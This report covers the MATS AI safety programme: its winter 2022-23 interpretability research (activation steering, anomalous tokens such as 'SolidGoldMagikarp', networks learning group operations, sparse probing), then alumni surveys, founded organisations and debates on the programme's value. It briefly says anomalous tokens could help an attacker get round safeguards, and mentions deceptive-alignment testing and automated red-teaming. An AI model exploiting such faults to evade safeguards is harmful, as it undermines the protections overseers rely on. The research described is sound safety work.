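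GPT-2 XL continued the words "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team chose the most striking of three attempts for examples like this. They also reported failures, such as being unable to find a vector that made GPT-2 write in French after an hour of trying.

Their measurements are better evidence than the examples:

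| Test | Model | Normal | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text mentions weddings | GPT-2 XL | about 2% | over 90% |
| Toxicity score | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 |
| Toxicity score | Llama 3 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Negative film review continues positively | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% |
| Negative film review continues positively | Llama 3 | 41.7% | 66.9% |
| Positive film review continues negatively | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% |
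| Positive film review continues negatively | Llama 3 | 13.8% | 26.8% |

The wedding vector barely affected GPT-2's answers to factual questions. Steering the film reviews had larger side effects, as the text was less fluent and Llama 3's positive continuations were less relevant to the review. The paper claims the best result to date for turning negative reviews positive, but this depends on Llama 3. On the older OPT model, a rival method succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for activation addition, though the rival method's text was much less fluent.

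It is surprising that this works, since nobody trained the models to cope with such changes. In most programs, adding a number to an arbitrary place in memory would produce nonsense. The result supports the idea that language models represent some concepts as directions in their activation space, so that moving the activations along the "love" direction makes loving text more likely.

Turner had the idea and found many of the vectors. Mini built infrastructure and tested other models, and Lisa Thiergart studied where in the text to add the vector. David Udell, from the summer cohort, wrote and edited the original post.

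Later researchers have kept the idea but changed the method. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over many pairs of examples and added it at every position after the user's prompt. Nina Rimsky was a scholar in summer 2023, and her paper now has more citations than Turner's. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activations instead of adding to them. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) propose further refinements, and both still cite Turner's paper.

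Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used the method to investigate models and found that further training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. Adding more of that shift can make the model produce text that reveals the subject.

The hope that steering would be more effective than prompting has held up less well. *AXBENCH* (2025) compared steering methods with prompting and further training on two of Google's Gemma models. Prompting controlled the models best, followed by further training. Activation addition is still useful for studying how a model works internally, but prompting is usually the better choice for simply changing the style of its answers.

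### Anomalous tokens

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made their discovery by accident while developing a way to find the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen word. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, sorted the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3 into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same odd strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", where they had expected words typical of each cluster. Many of these tokens had embeddings among the closest to the average of all the embeddings, not the closest to zero, as they had first guessed.

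When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every one of the 50,257 tokens and gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50. This left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments that ChatGPT turned into familiar words, such as "ysics", which became "physics". The other 133 or so had stranger effects. GPT-3 replied that it could not hear, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. Some of its answers varied between attempts, even at a setting that should always give the same answer.

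The likely cause is that developers choose tokens from the common strings in one collection of text, then train the model on another that they have filtered more carefully. A string that is common only in the first collection gets its own token but rarely appears in the training data. Many of the odd strings look like leftovers from online shops, game logs and Reddit. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of the post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, a reader linked several of them to a leaderboard for a Reddit community whose members count upwards together. A member's username appears with every number they post, which can be thousands of times.

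Rumbelow and Watkins called this a partial explanation because they could not say why such tokens lay near the average. Land and Bartolo supported the main idea in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They described the same fault in various models, caused by tokens that were nearly or entirely absent from training, and developed a way to detect such tokens automatically. Many of the original strings may have been nearly rather than entirely absent, as one person who traced their origins doubts that developers had excluded most of them altogether.

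ChatGPT had stopped behaving this way by 14 February 2023, and newer models use different sets of tokens. But a badly trained token can still break an application that feeds outside text into a model, or help an attacker get round safeguards.

### How small networks learn to combine operations

Chughtai's project began with a conversation at a party. Sam Marks, who was there, supplied the core idea and Nanda completed it, but Chughtai wrote the code, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper.

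In mathematics, a group is a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as doing one operation in the set. In the group of rotations of a square, for example, a quarter turn followed by a half turn is a three-quarter turn. Chughtai trained small neural networks to take two operations and output the single equivalent one, then worked out how the networks computed it.

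In the algorithm he and his co-authors described, the network represents each operation as a matrix, written ρ(a) for the operation a. It multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) to get ρ(ab). It then scores every possible answer c by undoing c and taking the trace, the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal:

score(c) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

For a rotation by an angle θ, the trace is 2 cos θ, which is highest when there is no rotation left. If a is a quarter turn and b is a half turn, the scores are:

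| Possible answer c | Rotation left after undoing c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No turn | 270° | 0 |
| Quarter turn | 180° | −2 |
| Half turn | 90° | 0 |
| Three-quarter turn | 0° | 2 |

The same steps work for any finite group, as long as each operation has a different matrix. Chughtai and colleagues studied in detail one network that had learned to combine the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in its scores, and deleting the other 15% did not worsen its performance. When they removed ρ(ab) for the more important set from the hidden layer, the network did worse than guessing.

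The project also tested universality, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same internal parts. If they do, a researcher who takes a small network apart also learns something about larger ones. The results were mixed. Across seven groups and two kinds of network, every network seemed to use the algorithm. But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and which sets a network learned, and how many, varied with the random numbers used to start its training.

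This bears on whether different minds will arrive at the same concepts, a question Callum McDougall had discussed in the pilot. These networks appeared to share a method but differed in the components they used for it. They were also tiny and performed a task with exact answers, so they provide little evidence about whether a large model's concepts will resemble ours.

Later work has made even the shared method less certain. Dashiell Stander and colleagues analysed similar networks and concluded that they relied on smaller groups within the full one. Wilson Wu and colleagues then found structure that both accounts had missed, and in 2025 published a fuller description that partly reconciles them. The dispute shows how hard it is to be sure of an explanation, even when the evidence looks strong and the network is small. The one Chughtai studied most closely had only 128 hidden neurons.

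### Sparse probing

Gurnee, a student at MIT, similarly asked whether a single neuron in a real language model stands for a single thing. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 features of text, such as its language or a word's part of speech, in seven models from EleutherAI's Pythia family. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, or weights.

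They trained probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting a feature from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. A sparse probe can use only a few, or just one. If a probe that reads one neuron can reliably identify French text, that neuron is probably related to French.

In the early layers, most of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, three neurons all responded to "social security", but each also responded to other phrases. Their combined activity separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because the other phrases did not activate all three together. This is called superposition, and it lets a model represent more features than it has neurons. Researchers had already seen it in toy networks, but Gurnee's team believed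 theirs was the first example among the neurons of a real language model.

The middle layers had neurons that seemed more specialised, including ones for French and the programming language Go. Switching off one French neuron in the smallest model increased its prediction error on French text by 8%. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, switching one off increased the error by only 0.2%. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but there were exceptions. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and constants in computer code.

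The paper shows how easily such results can mislead. One neuron that looked like an excellent detector of scientific paper titles also responded to section headings, which caused more than half of its activations. Neurons that appeared to recognise athletes in particular sports responded to the sports in general, except the one for hockey players, which seemed to respond to Canada.

A probe also needs labelled examples, so it can only find features that someone has thought of. Many researchers have since turned to sparse autoencoders, which extract a large set of features from a model's activations without labels. Lee Sharkey, who went on to become a MATS mentor, had proposed this use with two colleagues in 2022, and a team at Anthropic that included McDougall later applied sparse autoencoders to a commercial model. But in *AXBENCH*, simple methods that used labels detected named concepts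 better than sparse autoencoders did.

### Why did scholars turn to experiments?

The organisers do not seem to have explained why the winter's best-known work was so much more experimental than the summer's.

The explanation with the clearest evidence is the arrival of new mentors. Turner proposed and supervised the maze project and thought of activation addition, while Nanda supervised the work on groups and on sparse probing. Neither had mentored in the summer. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because some scholars with returning mentors also did this kind of work. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, worked under Hubinger and published on mechanistic interpretability.

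Open models and free software made the projects possible. Only Chughtai's project required training networks from scratch, and his were tiny. The others used existing networks, and several relied on TransformerLens, Nanda's software for reading and changing a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues urged curious readers to "just start looking", because such research is easy to begin even if it is hard to finish. GPT-2 had been public since 2019, so the availability of models does not explain the timing as well. TransformerLens and the Pythia models were newer and may have made more of a difference.

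The evidence that ChatGPT influenced the winter cohort is weak. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, more than a month after applications had closed, so it cannot have affected the choice of mentors or scholars. It might have influenced what scholars worked on, but only Rumbelow and Watkins studied it. They found it poorly suited to research because it changed daily and they could not control its settings, so they ran many of their tests on GPT-3.

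Scholars also kept publishing forum posts. Turner's team posted its predictions about the maze network before its results, and he collected these and three later posts in *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023). Mrinank Sharma then drafted most of the paper on the network, which came out in October, almost eight months after the Berkeley phase ended. Gavin Leech, at the University of Bristol, wrote the main text of the activation addition paper from an earlier post and designed new experiments for it. MATS lists neither Sharma nor Leech among the scholars on those papers. Rumbelow and Watkins published their discovery only as posts, and Hobbhahn also published his work on LessWrong.

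## Measuring what the programme achieved

In 2024 MATS asked alumni of its first four cohorts, from the pilot to summer 2023, what they had done since, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. The survey is the most detailed public record of what the early scholars did next, but it combines their results with those of the summer 2023 cohort, and more than half of the alumni did not reply.

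### What the alumni reported

Since starting the programme, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. Just over half (54%) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. When MATS asked how the programme had helped with these applications, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise, and 8% said it had not contributed.

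Respondents rated their peers slightly higher than mentorship, although the organisers had built the programme around mentors' time. Fellow scholars were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value for 82% of respondents, and 72% said the same of mentorship. MATS found that the less useful mentors generally had very little time for their scholars or little mentoring experience. Most respondents (63%) had met a research collaborator through the programme, while 15% had made no connections of the kinds MATS listed.

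MATS also asked whether it had done any harm. Many respondents said no, but others described downsides. One had strained their relationship with a PhD supervisor by taking time away to do unrelated work. A former machine learning engineer said they might have become a better engineer by staying in that job, and someone else said they would otherwise have spent more time learning to code. Another complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken time away from research. One person found the experience "slightly negative" overall because it left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community. MATS published only a selection of these comments, so it is unclear how common such complaints were.

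MATS first reported that 7% of survey respondents worked on capabilities, meaning research that makes AI more powerful, but later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. MATS explained that the original figure included two people who had not finished the programme before winter 2023–24 and two others who had replied too late for the rest of the statistics. Including the two late replies would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought that would be misleading because it would leave out other late replies.

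MATS published all three people's descriptions of their jobs. Two were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the main training of the company's models, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked on start-ups intended to improve AI safety, which does not sound much like capabilities research. Scholars on safety teams at AI companies generally described their work as alignment, so these percentages depend partly on how people labelled their jobs.

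### What the missing replies could hide

If 72 replies were 46% of the total, MATS surveyed about 157 people. It knew that 56 of them were working on alignment and 16 were not, which leaves 85 unknown. If a share p of those 85 were working on alignment, the share for all alumni was

(56 + 85p) / 157.

| Share of non-respondents working on alignment | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
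| 50% | 63% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The headline figure of 78% is right only if non-respondents were as likely to work on alignment as respondents. They were probably somewhat less likely, since people who have left the field have little reason to answer a survey about it, although people with demanding alignment jobs ignore surveys too. For jobs and internships alone, the replies show only that at least 22% of those surveyed had one in alignment.

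The replies are even less informative about the first three cohorts, because MATS did not break them down by cohort. Those cohorts had up to 94 scholars, or slightly fewer if some attended twice, and summer 2023 had about 60. In principle, all 56 people known to be working on alignment could have come from summer 2023. That is very unlikely, but the published survey does not rule it out, so it gives no minimum for how many people from the early cohorts were working on alignment.

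In its call for autumn 2026 applications, MATS said that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. Staff had said in 2024 that they were looking up where every former scholar worked, since this information is usually public. If the 80% comes from that search, non-response is much less of a problem. But "safety or security" is broader than alignment research, and MATS gave no separate figure for the early cohorts. Its home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, applies the 80% to alumni in general, without the cut-off date.

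### The 2025 survey

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies from all cohorts up to that summer. It adds little about the early cohorts. MATS broke down the results for 106 people whose latest cohort was summer 2023 or later, which leaves at most 17 whose latest cohort was one of the first three.

MATS concluded from this survey that alumni mainly credited the programme with giving them connections and a stronger résumé, and mentioned skills less often. Its own table puts skills first:

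| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The conclusion makes more sense if connections, résumés and references are counted as one category, which has 75 mentions to 32 for skills. But that category combines three options on the form, while skills was only one. If people could tick several boxes, as seems likely, the 75 may count the same person more than once.

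The employment figures are also hard to interpret. Of the ten respondents from summer 2023, nine reportedly worked at an AI safety organisation and eight at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced models. Either the two categories overlap heavily or the responses were miscoded. MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and advised treating the survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

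### Organisations that early scholars founded

Marius Hobbhahn, who worked under Hubinger in the winter cohort, founded Apollo Research in London in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) reports that during MATS he concluded that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing models for it. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", which gave him time to experiment and develop an agenda, and introduced him to Apollo's first members. On MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, he explained that founders need to know and trust each other, and that at MATS they could watch each other's research progress before committing to anything.

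Hobbhahn still runs Apollo in 2026, and Bergal lists it among the larger organisations doing technical or policy work on AI safety. Jesse Hoogland, from the same stream, still runs Timaeus, which pursues the agenda he helped to launch after MATS. He was more cautious about the programme's role, writing in the 2024 survey that something like his agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but probably more than a year later.

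Other founders have moved on to other work. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who joined MATS without an academic background, did contract work testing GPT-4 before its release and then co-founded PRISM Eval, which built an automated system for provoking bad behaviour in AI models. In the survey, a founder of PRISM Eval estimated that the company started more than six months earlier because of MATS, and said it might not have existed otherwise. Feuillade-Montixi is now starting another company, WeaveMind. Thomas Larsen continued his MATS research at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

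By May 2023 MATS also counted Leap Labs and a team that Vivek Hebbar had started at MIRI. The founders of Cadenza Labs, another alignment organisation, said in the 2024 survey that the organisation probably would not have existed without the programme. MATS now counts more than 30 initiatives founded by alumni across all cohorts and says that 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active.

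Some participants pursued research rather than founding organisations. Johannes Treutlein, from the summer cohort, began a doctorate at CHAI and has worked on testing alignment methods at Anthropic since 2024. A scholar from the extension that followed the winter cohort returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and tried to turn an idea from the programme into a thesis project. One respondent, whose cohort is unknown, had a postdoctoral job on another subject and thought about alignment in their spare time.

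### What would have happened otherwise

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a very weak claim, and MATS did not report how many people chose each word. Only 24% said the programme had brought publication forward by a month or more, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

Even a precise answer would be a guess, because Hobbhahn cannot observe the year he would have had without MATS. He had been studying machine learning to prepare for AI safety work since well before 2023, and had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to do alignment research in 2022. He might have met his co-founders elsewhere. Former scholars may also overstate how much a programme they enjoyed helped them, or understate it because they prefer to credit their own determination.

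A success that depended on several things can also be counted more than once. Besides MATS, Hobbhahn credits his grant, people in the Bay Area who encouraged him and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital. If Apollo needed all four, the people behind each could truthfully claim that it would not exist without them, and anyone who added up their claims would count Apollo four times. This already happens to some extent, as the organisers of AI Safety Camp, which Arun Jose attended before MATS, list two founders of Apollo and one of Leap Labs among their own successes.

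In *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), Kidd said he was not trying to take credit for every founder who came through MATS, because he expected most had already been interested in starting something.

His own career illustrates how hard it is to assign credit. He gave Bergal a list of seven influences in order of importance. The pilot's online reading group came fifth and its research phase seventh, behind his university effective altruism group, a book on existential risk and a workshop in Berkeley. Yet the research phase led directly to his job running MATS. (Bergal's account gives Wentworth as his mentor in that phase, so Hubinger may not have supervised everyone in it.)

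Bergal also published results from a wider survey that her team carried out in 2023 for Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder. It asked people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four greatest influences on their careers. Six of the 329 respondents named SERI MATS, compared with 82 who named a university group and 66 who named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. But fewer than 100 people had finished MATS by early 2023, and it is unclear how many of them answered the survey, so the results don't show what share of participants considered the programme a major influence.

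### Outside evaluations

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. She considered MATS one of the most transparent, but was struck that 30% of alumni in its 2024 survey said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that keen might well have entered alignment research anyway, in which case the survey may mostly measure how well MATS chooses people.

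Thomas-Walters also pointed out that a new job for a former scholar helps the field only if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. A survey of scholars cannot establish that, so someone would have to ask the employers.

She proposed comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. Selectors are poor at ranking candidates of similar ability, so the two groups should be much alike, and any large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. She cited one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. One of the two who went on to do best had at first seemed below average.

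Such a study would be difficult for the 2022 cohorts because each mentor judged applicants separately, with no common score. MATS could still look up what became of everyone who applied for summer 2022, and compare the roughly 31 accepted applicants with the roughly 63 rejected ones. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference would be more than 20 percentage points either way, so the comparison could detect a very large effect but would easily miss a moderate one. It would also make the programme look better than it was, because the accepted applicants were probably stronger to begin with.

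Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety sooner, and that the best applicants would presumably take a full-time job if they could get one. When another reader suggested admitting some applicants by lottery, he objected that there were only a few years left before AI matched human abilities and that every cohort mattered. Thomas-Walters answered that her design needed no lottery because it only examined past decisions. That seems right, especially for the early cohorts, since the people MATS turned away in 2022 have now had four years to show what they would do without it.

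Another reader objected, more persuasively, that a study of borderline applicants reveals little about a programme's value if a few exceptional people account for most of it. The study would show whether MATS helped its weakest scholars, but not whether exceptional ones such as Hobbhahn needed the programme.

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* names MATS among the early grants that turned out to have a large impact. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind that judgement, and a funder has some interest in concluding that it spent its money well.

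### The cost of a new researcher

The closest thing to an independent cost estimate is for a different programme, AI Safety Camp. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organisers, covered 101 people who had attended three online camps. Of these, 21 published work on AI for the first time after attending. After excluding people with earlier research experience, Arb judged that eight had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. It settled on a rate of 5–10% and a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, though a colleague led the assessment.

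Arb also ran a survey, in which four of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. The estimate depends heavily on the people who did not reply. If all of them would have answered no, the rate falls to four in 249, or 1.6%.

Arb could find no comparable estimate for MATS, but the programme's costs set a minimum. The winter 2022–23 cohort cost more than $60,000 per scholar, which would also be the cost per new researcher if every scholar entered the field because of MATS. If only one in ten did, the cost per new researcher would be more than $600,000.

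MATS looks like terrible value by this measure partly because it chose applicants who already wanted to work on alignment, rather than trying to convert people. Arb estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $80,000 to support a researcher for a year, so $60,000 would be a reasonable price for bringing each scholar's research career forward by a year, but a high one for only two months. Nobody has measured how much time MATS saved its scholars. The camp and MATS also served people at different stages, and at least one person went from the camp to the summer 2022 cohort and its extension.

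### The case against growing the field

As MATS expanded, some people in AI safety began to argue that the field should grow more slowly. Kidd recalls an influential 2022 memo against "mass movement building", which warned that rapid growth would dilute the field's quality. In May 2023 he replied to three such criticisms in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* and called them "real and important".

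One criticism was that there were too few jobs for the people these programmes trained. Kidd answered that alumni were creating jobs through Apollo, Leap Labs and Hebbar's team, and that growing interest in AI would bring more employers and funders. He would also count someone who returned to a university or company as a success if they did more work relevant to alignment or gained skills that an alignment employer might later want. That is a sensible way to judge a career, but it is so broad that almost any outcome could count as a success.

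There is evidence for both sides. Apollo later hired other researchers, and Kidd later said that 63% of scholars had applied for funding to continue independently after the programme and that 85% of those applicants had received it. But 29% of respondents to the 2024 survey were still working independently, and 39% said job recommendations would help them. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

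The problem has probably grown since. In 2025 Kidd wrote that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people employed in AI safety research was growing 1.25-fold. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes across the field would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

Critics also feared that such programmes would help capabilities research by drawing people into AI. Kidd replied that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway. The typical scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. If he was right and some of them would otherwise have worked on capabilities, MATS helped in two ways, by adding safety researchers and by reducing the number of capabilities researchers. But people who chose an alignment programme over a better-paid internship were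 perhaps the least likely to have worked on capabilities.

The last criticism was that newcomers would defer too much to their mentors. Kidd pointed to measures such as mixing the streams and requiring research plans, but the alumni surveys did not test whether these worked. One respondent to the 2024 survey said the most valuable part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". A critic might see this as deference, though an apprenticeship is also meant to teach how an expert thinks.

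### How many capabilities researchers is a safety researcher worth?

Kidd also argued that MATS would be worthwhile even if it produced some capabilities researchers. He estimated that adding one typical scholar to safety work would offset adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because the safety field had more easy problems left and most capabilities research was "pointless stuff like image generation". He thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce as many as one to five capabilities researchers.

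If a cohort produces five capabilities researchers, half to one extra safety researcher would make up for them at Kidd's ratio, and five would at a ratio of 1. About 45 of a cohort of 58 would go into safety if the survey's 78% held, but only those who would not otherwise have done safety work count as extra. If nine in ten would have done it anyway, the cohort adds 4.5 safety researchers. At a ratio of 1, it would then do slightly more harm than good if MATS was responsible for all five capabilities researchers. At a ratio of 5, the same cohort would do more than four times as much good as harm.

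The case for MATS does not require Kidd's ratio to be right, provided the programme made a real difference to a fair number of its scholars. If the ratio is 1, the case depends heavily on what would have happened without the programme, which the surveys cannot establish.

Kidd has since become more optimistic about the ratio, and now thinks that one safety researcher may offset about 100 capabilities researchers. He has said that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. If so, even if one safety researcher offsets only one capabilities researcher, MATS does net harm only if it is more than eight times as likely to be responsible for an alumnus's capabilities job as for a safety job.

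The weak point in this argument is the word "typical", because the two scholars on Anthropic's pretraining team were not making image generators. If one person in a job like that speeds up AI as much as ten typical capabilities researchers do, Kidd's original ratio of 5 to 10 falls to between 0.5 and 1. An average can also hide one very harmful career. In a comment on Kidd's 2025 post, someone who had helped with recruitment workshops for MIRI between 2018 and 2020 recalled that their clearest success in changing a participant's mind ended with that person quitting their job to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

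### The argument in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, Kidd was less sympathetic to the worry about dilution. He said he didn't "really understand this concern", because programmes and funders could keep their standards high however many people applied. AI companies had meanwhile doubled or tripled in size each year. He wanted more people to start organisations and thought the field gave researchers too much status compared with founders.

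Habryka replied that selection is harder than that, because when a field has money and prestige to offer, people learn to imitate whatever the selectors are looking for, and every signal of quality becomes less reliable. Kidd said he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards. This only partly answers Habryka, who also worried about applicants who get in by saying the right things.

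Another critic claimed MATS had dropped almost all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment, in favour of easier and less useful research. Kidd said this referred to two people, whom MATS had turned down after consulting its selection committee and feedback from past scholars. The critic accepted this and called MATS the best-run organisation they had come across, but still thought Kidd should take responsibility for deciding which research mattered instead of leaving it to a committee.

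Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Bergal that MATS had helped to produce a huge amount of research that he was glad existed. He added that anyone whose rule of thumb would have led them not to work on MATS in its early days had turned out to be wrong. His opinion carries some weight because he has worked in the field for years, but Redwood has also hired through the programme.

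Much of the remaining disagreement is about jobs at AI companies. Kidd estimated in 2025 that about 2% of alumni worked on capabilities at frontier labs and 22% on safety at for-profit companies. He counts the second group as a success, and without it the share of alumni working in AI safety would fall from 80% to 58%. Some of his critics think that safety work at these companies mainly makes them look responsible, or ask why charitable money should train staff for some of the richest firms.
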